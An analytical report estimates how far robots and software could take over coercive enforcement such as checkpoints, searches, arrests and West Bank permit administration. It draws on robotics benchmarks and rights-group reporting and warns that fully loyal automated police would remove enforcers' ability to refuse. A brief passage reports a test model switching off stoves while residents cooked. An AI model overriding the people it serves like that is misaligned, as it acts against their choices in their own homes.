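# Coercive tasks that resist automation: checkpoints, searches, arrest, detention and occupation

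## Close-contact enforcement and how to tell whether a machine can do it

States carry out many of their orders at close range. A soldier at a checkpoint stops a car and looks at the driver's papers. Police officers search a flat, or take hold of a man who does not want to come with them. A guard counts prisoners and unlocks doors, and an official in an occupied town decides who gets a travel permit. A close-contact task is one that someone does within reach or speaking distance of the person it targets, and an enforcer is a person who does such tasks for a state. Machines already do parts of this work, such as matching a face to a passport. It is harder to say how much of the rest they could take over, partly because people use words like "autonomous" loosely and one task usually consists of many steps.

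### Enforcers can refuse

A ruler who wants a crowd dispersed or an opponent arrested depends on other people to do it, and they do not always do so. Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* (1999) describes the evening of 9 October 1989 in Leipzig, when the leaders of East Germany's ruling party, the SED, meant to stop a protest march. The police had about 8,000 people, including soldiers, state security units and factory militiamen. The day before, they had rehearsed a plan to push people away before a march could form and, if that failed, to split the march, encircle the pieces and arrest the ringleaders. The commanders expected up to 50,000 demonstrators, but more than 70,000 came. At 6.35 p.m. the Leipzig police chief got the interior minister's consent to protect his own forces instead of attacking, and the acting party secretary then ordered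 them to leave the marchers alone unless the marchers attacked. The march had already passed the railway station when Berlin rang back about breaking it up there.

Accounts differ on how much Berlin had to do with this. According to *October 9, 1989*, by the local museum Runde Ecke Leipzig, nobody could reach the party leader, Erich Honecker, by telephone, and the acting secretary revoked the order on his own authority. Revolution89's *9 October in Leipzig* also describes the forces withdrawing, having received no orders from Berlin to intervene. It was not a mutiny in the usual sense. Hertle thinks the unexpected size of the crowd broke the commanders' will to act. But some of the enforcers had made their choice before the march began. Five militia companies turned out at between 40.2 and 58.3 percent of their strength because half the men had stayed at home or changed sides.

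Members of security forces who refuse orders often do so by staying at home. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, separated the forms that disloyalty in security forces can take and found that nonviolent campaigns make shirking, open criticism and the withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and side-switching are associated with violent campaigns. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, count standing idly by as defection and conclude that defection substantially raises a nonviolent campaign's chances of success. A robot does not refuse in this way, which is why *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns about dictators with wholly loyal automated police, and why *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) lists the discretion of the security forces among the checks on government that AI could weaken.

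### What the work demands

Whether a machine could replace the militiaman depends on what his work requires, which is mainly four things. He needs perception to tell whether a face matches a photograph or what the lump under a coat is. He needs physical skill and force for everything from opening a suitcase to holding someone who struggles. He needs judgement when the rule does not settle a case, for example, when the permit ran out yesterday and the child on the back seat has a fever. And he needs social interaction to persuade, calm and threaten people and to read what they are about to do.

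How much each demand matters at a given step depends on how the person responds. A compliant person lifts his arms for the search. A passively resisting person refuses to move, so somebody has to move him. An actively resisting person fights or runs. Police may log all three encounters as a "search", but a machine that can search the compliant person may be useless with the other two.

These demands resemble an older list from labour economics. In *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, Frey and Osborne named social intelligence, creativity, and perception and manipulation as the bottlenecks to computerisation. They also expected automated workers in warehouses, hospitals and airports long before homes and offices, because unstructured surroundings are hard for machines. Enforcement requires judgement more than creativity, so judgement replaces creativity in the list here. Much enforcement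 also happens in places they thought difficult for machines, such as people's homes.

*How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) gives a finer list of 16 robot capabilities, drawn from 78 academic, industry and standards documents. They include touch and force sensing, handling soft objects, commonsense reasoning and communicating with people. None of them covers handling a person who pulls away. The closest to an arrest is "physical collaboration and assistance", which means supporting or guiding people and sharing physical tasks with them.

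Sartor and colleagues then score occupations. They have a language model rate how closely each capability relates to each of 52 worker abilities in O\*NET, a US database of occupations, and weight the ratings towards the abilities that matter most in a given job. Of 774 occupations, pile-driver operators score highest and teachers of foreign languages lowest. They call the result an upper bound because it leaves out whether present hardware can do the work, what it would cost and whether the law allows it. A high score therefore does not show that a machine does the job now. A score for a whole occupation is also too coarse here, since a prison officer fills in forms, watches screens and breaks up fights on the same shift.

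### Who is directing the machine

A human drives a teleoperated machine from a distance, moment by moment. A machine under supervised autonomy acts by itself while a human watches and can step in. An autonomous machine performs the step without a human directing it at the time.

Supervised autonomy is an ambiguous category, because supervision can take anywhere from a few seconds an hour to the whole shift. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on ground robots, treats it as a move from continuous control to intermittent supervision, with the robot requesting help only when it needs it. But *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (2019) describes four levels of supervised autonomy, and the middle two still require continuous supervision, so the human cannot leave even though he no longer steers.

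Talking robots vary widely in how much a human controls them. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023) describes an experiment in which one person monitored several robots as they dealt with passers-by in a shopping mall. The robots planned their own speech, gestures and movements. The operator occasionally supplied information and took direct control only in rare cases, when a customer asked something unexpected or an obstacle blocked the way. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) covers studies in which an experimenter may approve each reply from a language model before the robot speaks it. A passer-by could hardly tell these two arrangements apart.

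Whether a weapon is labeled autonomous depends on policy as well as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril markets it as operator-supervised, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on every attack. If an army dropped this rule, the same drone would be autonomous.

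Official definitions help only partly. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in a 2026 memorandum, covers both lethal and non-lethal force but not unarmed platforms. It would presumably apply to a robot with a stun device, but it would not apply to an unarmed gate that determines who may enter a town.

### Doing a step, helping with it, removing it

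At a checkpoint, an automatic gate that compares a traveller's face with the passport and then opens automates the identity check. A handheld scanner that brings up the traveller's record helps a soldier do the check, perhaps faster, but he still has to be there. If the authorities close the road, the check is no longer done at all. Closing the road may save more staff than any robot would, but it should not count as automation because it replaces the task with a different form of control.

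### Counting the human time that is left

*Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) dismisses the full automation of whole operations as far-fetched, but notes that smaller tasks within an operation, such as suturing, are more feasible to automate. We can analyze enforcement the same way by listing its steps, identifying whether a person or a machine does each one, and adding up the human time that remains.

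Write mᵢ for the human minutes that step i takes without the machine (the number of times it happens, multiplied by its length and by the number of staff) and aᵢ for the share of those minutes that the machine takes over. Then:

human time left = Σ mᵢ × (1 − aᵢ)

The share is measured in minutes of human work, not cases. If a search that used to take an officer on the spot ten minutes now takes an officer in a control room ten minutes with a robot, the share is zero, because the work has only moved. If a scanner cuts a three-minute search to two minutes, the share is one third.

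In an invented example, a hundred people come to a gate. Each goes through a 30-second identity check, ten also get a three-minute body search, and two officers hold one of those ten for 40 minutes. An automatic gate then takes over every identity check.

| Step | People | Minutes each | Officers | Staff minutes before | Staff minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
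| Body search | 10 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Holding a suspect | 1 | 40 | 2 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | | | | 160 | 110 |

Although 90 in 100 travellers now pass without meeting an officer, the gate saves only 50 of the original 160 minutes of work, or 31 percent. Half of the original time went on a single person. A device that allowed one officer to hold him instead of two would save 40 minutes, nearly as much as automating the identity check for everybody.

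Errors also reduce the saving. If the gate wrongly rejects five travellers and an officer needs three minutes to clear each of them, that adds back 15 minutes, and the saving falls to 35 minutes, or 22 percent.

The sum leaves out standby staff, who are seldom needed but must be close enough to respond, unless their waiting is counted as a separate step. It also counts all minutes equally, although a ruler may find it much easier to recruit someone to check passports than someone to drag a neighbour out of a crowd.

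### Grades of evidence

The calculation is only as reliable as the figure for the share, and the evidence for that figure can be very thin. A demonstration shows that a machine did something at least once, in conditions its makers chose. A pilot uses the machine in a real setting, but in a limited area or for a limited purpose, often with extra staff. In routine use, an organisation relies on the machine every day, so its failures have consequences and tend to be noticed.

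Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, grade robotic tasks on a five-level scale: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. In their examples from February 2026, they graded furniture assembly as early research because a robot at Berkeley positioned the planks for a shelf but a human did all the screwing. They graded package sorting as validated in the lab. Figure's humanoid robot had sorted packages for an hour in an unedited video with over 95 percent success, but it was about four times slower than a worker, and they knew of no real deployment. Even the top grade leaves some work to humans. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads boxes from containers in commercial warehouses, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot first.

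Any of these grades can involve claims by the maker. The battery manufacturer CATL uses humanoid robots in a real factory to insert connectors into battery packs, but the 99 percent reliability figure is the company's own. Just Security remarks that arms contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win the contract.

Viewers cannot be expected to correct for this by eye. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, showed robot videos to 9,341 people in six countries. Those who saw the videos without any explanation judged correctly whether a human was teleoperating the robot 52.4 percent of the time, barely better than chance. They recognised 64.7 percent of the teleoperated videos but only 44.6 percent of the others, so if anything they suspected a hidden operator too often. They still tended to overestimate what the robots could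 do. A written disclosure raised the overall rate of correct judgements by only 2.9 percentage points. The participants were members of the public. A police force's technical staff would probably do better, but ministers and journalists may well not.

Enforcement machines face a difficulty that warehouse machines do not, because the people they are used on adapt. The Department of Defense requires testing that gives confidence its weapons will work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", including any practicable countermeasures. Rivière and Denain warn against assuming that a robot's skill carries over to new objects and places unless this has been shown, and the same caution applies to new kinds of people. A trial with cooperative volunteers is evidence of how a machine handles compliant travellers, but not of how it handles someone who arrives with a borrowed passport,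 or who sits down in front of the gate and refuses to move.

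## What robots could do with hands and bodies by late 2026

When a man sits down in front of a gate and will not move, someone has to lift him. The robots that might do this are general-purpose ones, which follow spoken or written instructions instead of repeating one programmed movement. Their makers have tested them mostly in factories, kitchens and laundries, where they handle objects such as brackets, bowls and towels. These objects do not pull away, so the robots would presumably do worse with an unwilling person.

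### From camera image to movement

Most of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) traces the approach to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google had trained a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that could also process images to generate robot actions directly.

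Developers of humanoid robots (robots with arms and a roughly human shape, on legs or wheels) often combine two models. As SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains, one model plans the task, and a vision-language-action model turns the plan into low-level commands. If someone tells the robot to clear a table, the first model's plan might start with the cups, and the second model would move the arm to a cup.

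A robot on legs also needs a much faster controller, because it can lose its balance before a large model has finished processing an image. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a controller from Nvidia's GEAR Lab and its collaborators. HOVER converts a target, such as hand positions, joint angles or a walking speed, into motor signals at high frequency. It learned to do this in simulation and then worked on real robots without further training.

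Robots learn to use their hands mainly from human demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Benjie Holson, who devised a set of household challenges known as the Robot Olympics, says that someone teleoperates the robot through a task hundreds of times and developers then train a model on the recordings. This process is slow, and Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley argues in Design World's *Robotics Handbook 2025* (2025) that training robots for real tasks is an order of magnitude harder than training a chatbot on text from the web. That text already exists, but few people have recorded how hard their fingers press when they handle an object such as a wet plate.

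Developers partly overcome the shortage by training one model on broad data before tuning it for a task. Rivière and Denain cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The broadly trained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks.

In 2026 general language models also became serious competitors. They control a robot by writing and running code, much as they would operate a computer. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found that these models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. So a language model can replace the planner, but it still needs a controller like HOVER to drive the joints.

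### Why touching things is harder than crossing a room

Delivery robots are in commercial use, while most robots that handle objects remain in laboratories. Rivière and Denain give three reasons: navigation tolerates larger errors, it involves no contact forces, and skills learned in simulation carry over to it more reliably. A robot that is ten centimetres off course while crossing a room will usually still arrive, but it will miss a glass if its hand is off by the same distance. Soft things such as sleeves and cables are harder still to handle because they change shape whenever the robot touches them.

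All of this concerns contact that the robot has planned. When an elbow catches on a shelf or somebody grabs the robot's wrist, the force comes at a time and place the robot did not plan for, and its own arm may block the camera's view of the contact. The robot then has to work out what happened while keeping its balance.

A language model controlling a robot can recognise an object and still grip it badly. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on RoboColiseum, a set of simulated tests in which language models controlled robots. In one test, the model correctly identified a cooking pot but gripped it badly. After the testers added a hint to grip the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. All four language models did worse than a specialised robot model at general handling tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

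Touch sensors have turned out to matter less than Holson expected. When he visited the company Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots inserted a key and spread peanut butter by vision alone, with more demonstrations making up for the lack of touch. Vision alone may not help much with searching someone's clothes, because a coat hides objects from the camera.

Humanoid hands are much more reliable at some tasks than others. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports success rates for Google DeepMind's July 2026 model on the humanoid Apollo. With multi-fingered hands, the robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts but screwed in a bulb in only 36 percent. It tied a trash bag in 44 percent and completed a dustpan task in 32 percent. With another type of hand, it picked things up from a shelf in 76.3 percent of attempts and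 from the floor in 45.7 percent, presumably because bending down makes reaching and balancing harder.

### Results from late 2026

Google DeepMind announced the next version on 10 November in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). It had tested the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, using Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), one model tracked the workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot had to take loose metal brackets from a bin in the order the line needed them and put each into the right container. It succeeded 96 percent of the time.

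This was autonomous work in a real factory, a much stronger result than a laboratory demonstration. But *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that Google DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line. The company also tested the model in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying bows on gift boxes and pipetting liquids. Success rates rose by 30 to 100 percent over the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task.

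Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well language models perform tasks they had not been trained on. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, the model had five practice episodes and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

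The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. Astra made no mistakes on a toy piano, an abacus and a task that involved fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Specially trained robots do better with dishes. By February 2026 the company Figure had shown a humanoid loading a dishwasher, adding detergent and starting it. Rivière and Denain put its speed at roughly 40 percent below a human's.

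Benchmark scores can overstate how many jobs a robot finishes. Astra's overall score of 71.0 from Artificial Analysis included partial credit for unfinished episodes. The tests in *π0.7* (2026) also award separate points for pulling a trash bag off the corners of its bin, lifting it out and setting it down. Partial credit helps developers see where a robot fails, but an officer would still have to complete any search the robot left unfinished.

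#### Unfamiliar homes

*HomeLoop* (2026) measures how well a simulated robot performs outside the home in which its developers first tested it. Google's open model Gemma controlled the robot in ten other homes. It attempted only tasks that a scripted program had completed there, so each task was possible. Gemma passed 73 of 174 combinations of home and task, or 42.0 percent. If it had done as well as in the original home, it would have passed 105, or 60.3 percent.

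Gemma also intervened when it should not have in 15 episodes, though it had never done so in the main house. In seven of the eight homes where the researchers ran the relevant task, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. For someone considering robots in other people's homes, this is arguably more worrying than the lower pass rate, because the robot carried out the movement well but misjudged the situation.

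Results on cloth and clutter vary widely by task. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested control programs on simulated layouts that were new to them. After a round of improvement, the programs folded clothes in 59.1 percent of trials, stacked bowls in 86.4 percent and poured liquid into a cup every time. They inserted a key in 18.2 percent, packed objects into a box in 6.8 percent and never put away a laptop and headphones.

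Robots have had some success in unfamiliar homes too. Rivière and Denain report that a robot running a Physical Intelligence model folded 50 items it had never handled, in a home it had never been in. A robot running an earlier model, trained on data from around 104 homes, made beds and tidied bedrooms in new homes but often failed on the first try. The most reliable folding was on a narrower task. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4 percent.

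#### Drawers and doors

In a few generations, language models have become much better at using robots to open drawers. *ASPIRE* (2026) tested them on the bottom drawer of a simulated cabinet, where the handle is so low that the robot has to tilt its hand. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never reached the handle in 50 trials, while Opus 5.5 opened the drawer in 90 percent of trials. In a simulated kitchen, the system in *HarnessPAI* (2026) opened drawers in 20 of 20 attempts and cabinets in 18 of 20, but took an object out of a drawer and put it on the counter in only 15 of 20.

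### What a four percent failure rate does over twenty steps

A house search or an arrest involves many more steps than opening a drawer. If each step succeeds or fails independently, a robot that succeeds at 96 percent of steps would complete 20 in a row about 44 percent of the time (0.96²⁰). To finish nine in ten of these 20-step jobs, it would need to succeed at about 99.5 percent of steps.

Real failures are not independent, which can raise the share of jobs a robot completes. Suppose a robot never fails in half the homes it enters and fails at 8 percent of steps in the other half. Its average success rate is still 96 percent per step, but it now completes about 59 percent of its jobs because the failures cluster in the same homes. A cleaning company could serve only the easy homes, but police can't choose which homes to search by how easily a robot can work in them.

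In the simulated kitchens, success drops from short to long tasks, but less regularly than the formula predicts. The model in *ZimaBlue* (2026) averaged 78.1 percent success on single tasks such as closing a fridge. Among longer tasks, it prepared coffee in 22 percent of trials and packed identical lunches in 6 percent, yet it scrubbed a cutting board in 90 percent. At 78.1 percent per step, independent errors would take about eleven steps to bring success down to 6 percent. *RoboCasa365* (2026), which supplied these kitchens, reports that its own model failed at packing lunches because it picked items from the fridge unreliably and put some into the wrong container. Some of the loss therefore comes from losing track of the job, which single-step tests do not measure.

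#### Noticing a failure and trying again

A robot that drops a bracket can pick it up, provided it notices. Let q be the share of failures that the robot both detects and can still put right. If it gets one more attempt at each step, and that attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, its success per step becomes:

p + (1 − p) × q × p

With p at 96 percent, this gives the following results over 20 steps.

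| Failures the robot can detect and retry | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 44% |
| Half | 97.9% | 66% |
| Four in five | 99.1% | 83% |
| All | 99.8% | 97% |

Retrying thus helps as much as a large improvement in the robot's basic skill, but only if q is high, and detection is still imperfect. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested models on 225 simulated attempts with drawers and doors, about half of which failed. Given one successful and one failed attempt, the original model rated the successful one higher 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. More varied training raised this to 84 percent. A different kind of training focused on grasping made the model's predictions respond more strongly to bad actions, but the model then opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28.

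Better feedback also saves time. 华尔街见闻 reports that in the RoboColiseum tests, removing information on how far each movement had missed its target cut success at following instructions from 90 to 80 percent and raised the average time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Google's newer planning models are meant to supply such feedback from live video. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model is 91.3 percent accurate at finding the right moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee.

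A second attempt may also be no better than the first. Opus 4.6 could have kept trying the bottom drawer without success. When RoboColiseum removed the record of earlier actions, the model failed in two of four layouts, each time by repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

For enforcement, the ability to recover from a failure matters most. A robot that drops a bracket while sorting parts can pick it up again. During an arrest, a suspect who slips out of the robot's grip can run away, and the robot can't undo an injury such as a broken wrist. The chance of recovering from a failure would therefore probably be much lower in an arrest than in sorting parts, however good the robot's cameras are.

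A person can also fix a robot's failures. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm that picks and stows goods, calls for human help in the rare cases it cannot handle. A robot that succeeded at 96 percent of steps and called someone after each failure would call 0.8 times per 20-step job on average. That is manageable in a warehouse, where a worker can walk over from the next aisle, but every checkpoint or cell block would need standby staff nearby.

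### Hardware

Better software does not make a hand last longer. The Apollo 2's hand has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, while a simple gripper only opens and closes. A hand with more moving parts has more that can wear out or break, especially if someone twists a finger on purpose. A buyer cannot tell how many months a hand would survive such use from a success rate measured in a trial of unknown length.

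Robots that can move heavy loads exist, but they mostly run on wheels. Amazon's wheeled robot Proteus moves loads of up to 400 kilograms across warehouse floors. A humanoid has to hold its load out in front of its body, where the weight tips it forward, and its arms also limit what it can lift. *HomeLoop* excluded about a third of its combinations of task and home because the home lacked the right items or the task exceeded the robot's reach or carrying ability. These were ordinary household tasks, far lighter than lifting an adult.

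Legged robots handle stairs and rough ground better than wheeled ones. But a legged robot that loses power may collapse onto the person it is holding, while a wheeled one generally stays upright. Wheeled robots also run longer on a charge, 10 to 20 hours against two for the best four-legged robots, according to Rivière and Denain. At two hours per charge, covering an eight-hour guard shift would take four charges or several robots working in turn.

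The robots themselves no longer cost very much. The same review lists the Unitree G1 at $13,500, 1X's Neo at $20,000 or $500 a month, and Figure's humanoid at $130,000. Running them can cost more. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, finds that the leading language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model fees. Most of that time and money goes on failed attempts, since a single attempt works out to about three minutes and $12.

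### Robots that handle patients

In civilian life, the closest equivalent to an officer physically handling a person is a nurse lifting a patient or helping one to dress. In 2015 the Japanese research institute RIKEN presented Robear, a robot that could lift a patient from a bed into a wheelchair, but it remained experimental. Autonomous wheelchairs from the company WHILL already carry passengers between floors at Tokyo's Narita Airport, but the passengers have to sit down in them first.

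Care robots rely on the patient's cooperation. A patient being dressed usually holds out an arm, and one being lifted tries not to wriggle. Lifting someone who has gone limp in protest is like lifting a patient too weak to help, so we may eventually learn something about handling passive resistance from care robots. We will learn less from them about handling people who fight, because a nurse would normally stop if a patient started hitting out.

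Robots have not always saved work, even with cooperative patients. According to *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, staff at Japanese care facilities that tried robots had to look after the robots as well as the patients, which increased their workload. They typically stopped using the robots within a few days.

### Forecasts and how they have held up

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT and chief technology officer of Robust AI, doubts that language models will help robotics much. "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way," he argues, and adds that nobody has deployed these models at scale. Later results count against his first claim. By November 2026 language models held the first two places in Playground's index of robot control, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Brooks still has a point about low-level control,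 since Anthropic found that language models could not control a humanoid without a controller trained for the purpose.

Goldberg's argument that training data is scarce implies slow progress. It fits dedicated robot models reasonably well, since Playground finds that they are still improving at the pace of the past two years. The sudden gains came from language models, which were trained mostly on data from outside robotics. The newest language models control robots much better than their coding skill would predict, and Playground suggests that their developers may have begun to tune them for robots.

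Holson, too, "wildly underestimated what's possible," he told Scientific American. He meant his Robot Olympics to go beyond what vision and simple grippers could do, but Physical Intelligence's robots beat the test within months. Still, the robots succeeded in only about 52 percent of attempts on average, and Rivière and Denain found no evidence that the robot that unlocked a door could open a different lock.

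Frey and Osborne's older forecast that robots would come late to homes and offices has held up better. Robots now move goods through warehouses and hospitals, and passengers through an airport, but household robots are still mostly in testing.

The optimistic MIT essay *Robot-Use Agents* predicts that AI agents may soon be able to operate any robot, as they already operate software. It expects developers to overcome two present obstacles, which are the delay while a model thinks and lower reliability than established robotic systems. Playground takes a similar view and measures progress by the odds that the leading model outscores π0, the best model in its index in October 2024. These odds doubled about every five months for two years, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. If that continues for another year, the leading model would complete about nine in ten of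 the hardest tasks, at about $12 each, compared with about a quarter of them at the older pace.

Three months is a short period on which to base a one-year forecast, but the gains were large and included precision tasks, where Playground had measured no progress in the previous year. The fall in cost comes entirely from robots failing less often, so the forecast does not depend on them moving faster. An officer can search a suitcase in much less than three minutes, but a robot that takes three minutes and rarely fails could still be useful at a gate where travellers are prepared to wait.

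## Keeping registers and issuing permits in occupied territory

Officials often decide whether a traveller may pass before he reaches a gate. This decision requires no grip or balance, so software should get further with this work than robots have with physical tasks such as laundry. The work matters most under occupation, which in law means a foreign army's effective control of territory without the sovereign's consent. An occupying army that stays has to count the residents, classify them, issue permits, answer complaints, keep the water running and deal with mayors. Israel has done this in the West Bank since 1967, and lawyers, journalists and the Israeli state have described the system in some detail.

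### Counting and classifying residents

An occupier usually starts with a population register, an official list of residents to which it attaches permits and restrictions. Israel built its register from a census in September 1967. Human Rights Watch's *Forget About Him, He's Not Here* (2012) reports that the census counted 954,898 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza but left out at least 270,000 who had fled the war or were abroad. One father in Gaza told the soldiers that his son was studying in Cairo, and a soldier told him to forget about his son, who got onto the register in 2007.

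Palestinians need to be on the register to get an identity card, which soldiers ask for at checkpoints. Under the Oslo Accords of 1993, the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, is supposed to run the register. In practice, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2025), recognition depends entirely on COGAT, the Israeli defence ministry's unit for civilian matters in the Palestinian territories. The Palestinian Authority collects applications and passes them on. It estimated that between 2000 and 2005 it forwarded more than 120,000 requests for family reunification that Israel never processed.

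Israel attributed the freeze to the breakdown in relations after the uprising of 2000, in which Palestinian armed groups killed hundreds of Israeli civilians. Human Rights Watch objects that Israel kept registering births with the Palestinian Authority's help throughout those years, so the two sides could evidently still cooperate.

Software can merge lists and flag duplicates, but it would not have found the student in Cairo, because the rule excluded him. It also cannot count people who avoid census takers. Savage (1984), in *Pass Laws and the Disorganization and Reorganization of the African Population*, reports that South Africa's 1970 census is thought to have missed about half the population of Soweto. Many of those missed presumably had no legal right to live there and did not want to be found.

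### Permits and security blocks

West Bank Palestinians generally need a permit to enter Israel, East Jerusalem or the "seam zone", the land between Israel's separation barrier and the 1949 armistice line. They apply for permits to work, trade, farm, pray or see a doctor, and in the seam zone even to live in their own homes. For most of these permits they first need a magnetic card, according to *Magnetic card* by MachsomWatch, an Israeli women's group that monitors checkpoints and helps applicants. The card stores data on the holder's face, fingerprints and palm, and allows a machine at a gate to recognise them.

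A program could easily apply some of the rules, such as those for Friday prayers in Ramadan 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Increases Work Permits for Gaza Palestinians* reports that COGAT admitted men from 55, women from 50 and children up to 12, with a cap of 10,000 people and a permit for each day. Other rules require someone to go and look. *From Temporary Measures to Permanent Policy*, a June 2026 paper by the Israeli human rights group HaMoked, says that in November 2025 the army stopped basing farming permits mainly on land ownership and began to require "agricultural need". Somebody therefore has to decide how many days a year a farmer needs to tend an olive grove, which a computer can't look up the way it can find an owner in a land register.

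A security block can override all of this. MachsomWatch's *Blacklisting* lists who imposes one:

- Shin Bet, the internal security service, blocks people it considers a threat.
- The police block people caught in Israel without a permit or with a forged one, and people they suspect of crimes.
- The Operations Branch of the Civil Administration, COGAT's arm in the West Bank, blocks people for unpaid fines or for misusing a permit.

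The group says more than 500,000 people are blocked, most of whom do not know why. It adds that even Civil Administration officers do not always know Shin Bet's instructions. The official at the counter may therefore be enforcing a decision he cannot explain or check.

### What the app changed

In February 2019 COGAT introduced a phone app, Al-Munasiq ("the coordinator"). According to COGAT's page for the app in Apple's app store, *المنسق*, users can view their permits, check for security blocks, fill in a form asking COGAT to lift one, and use a chatbot. The app took over at least some of the permit offices' work. When the offices closed during the coronavirus pandemic, Israel told Palestinians to use it to find out whether their permits were still valid.

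At first, Palestinians had to give the app access to their phone's location, camera, messages and files, according to The New Arab's *Israeli government accessed Palestinians' cell phone data through app* (2020), which relays reporting by the newspaper Haaretz. The terms let COGAT use the data for "any purpose, including security purposes". The Civil Administration said it needed the location to schedule checkpoint appointments and the camera and files to scan documents, and that it collected information to prevent identity theft. HaMoked petitioned Israel's High Court, and COGAT changed the terms. According to Privacy International's *Israel requires Palestinian residents to open phone data to military*, the court then dismissed the petition on the grounds that HaMoked should have waited longer for a reply, and HaMoked asked what the army had already taken from people's phones. The app's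 store page now lists contact details, identifiers and diagnostics linked to the user as data the app may collect.

Applicants can use the app instead of queuing. It may show them what kind of block they have, but to ask for the reason they still have to wait for a Shin Bet officer, who will usually not tell them and may try to recruit them as informants. MachsomWatch also found that people whose requests fail through the app get no reply, so they cannot tell when they may apply again.

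Staff no longer handle some queries, but they now carry out more inspections. In its *Respondent's Update Notice* (2024), the State Attorney's Office told the High Court that the state had stopped renewing seam-zone business permits automatically after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, citing worsening security in the northern West Bank. It said staff now visited every business to check that it was genuine and how many workers it needed. By October 2024 the state had approved about 813 permits for traders, 90 percent of the pre-war number, but only 1,462 for their employees, down from about 6,000. In a July 2026 paper with the same title as its June one, HaMoked reports that the army approved 5,093 of 11,549 applications from business owners and workers in 2025, or 44 percent.

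An app may save little staff time under such rules. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes for each of those 11,549 applications and every fifth one requires a two-hour visit. The desk work would take about 1,900 hours and the visits 4,600, so an app that did all the desk work would save 29 percent of the staff's time.

### How errors surface and who corrects them

HaMoked's *Mass Rejection of Applications for "Permanent Resident in the Seam Zone" Permits* (2025) describes how Beit Iksa, a village of about 2,000 people north-west of Jerusalem, went through nearly the whole procedure within a few months. The army surveyed the population in August 2025 and declared the area closed on 7 September. Some villagers received permits in the app. The others had to go to the district office, where officials submitted applications on their behalf, and the app then listed these lifelong residents as "new".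 Dozens later learned from the village council that the authorities had refused them permits on security grounds.

HaMoked pointed out that the army's own regulations do not allow a security block to disqualify anyone who lived in the zone before its closure. In September 2026 soldiers were keeping about 30 people from their homes because they lacked permits, according to Middle East Eye's *Residents of West Bank's Beit Iksa prevented from accessing their homes* (2026). In November the Palestinian state news agency WAFA reported new revocations in *Israel revokes permits for residents of villages northwest of Jerusalem* (2026).

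Software could have caught both problems. For years the army had used a list of residents to let villagers through the checkpoint, so a simple match against that list would have shown that the villagers were not new. A language model could also have compared each refusal with the regulations before anyone sent it. But someone in the army would have had to want that check and act on the result.

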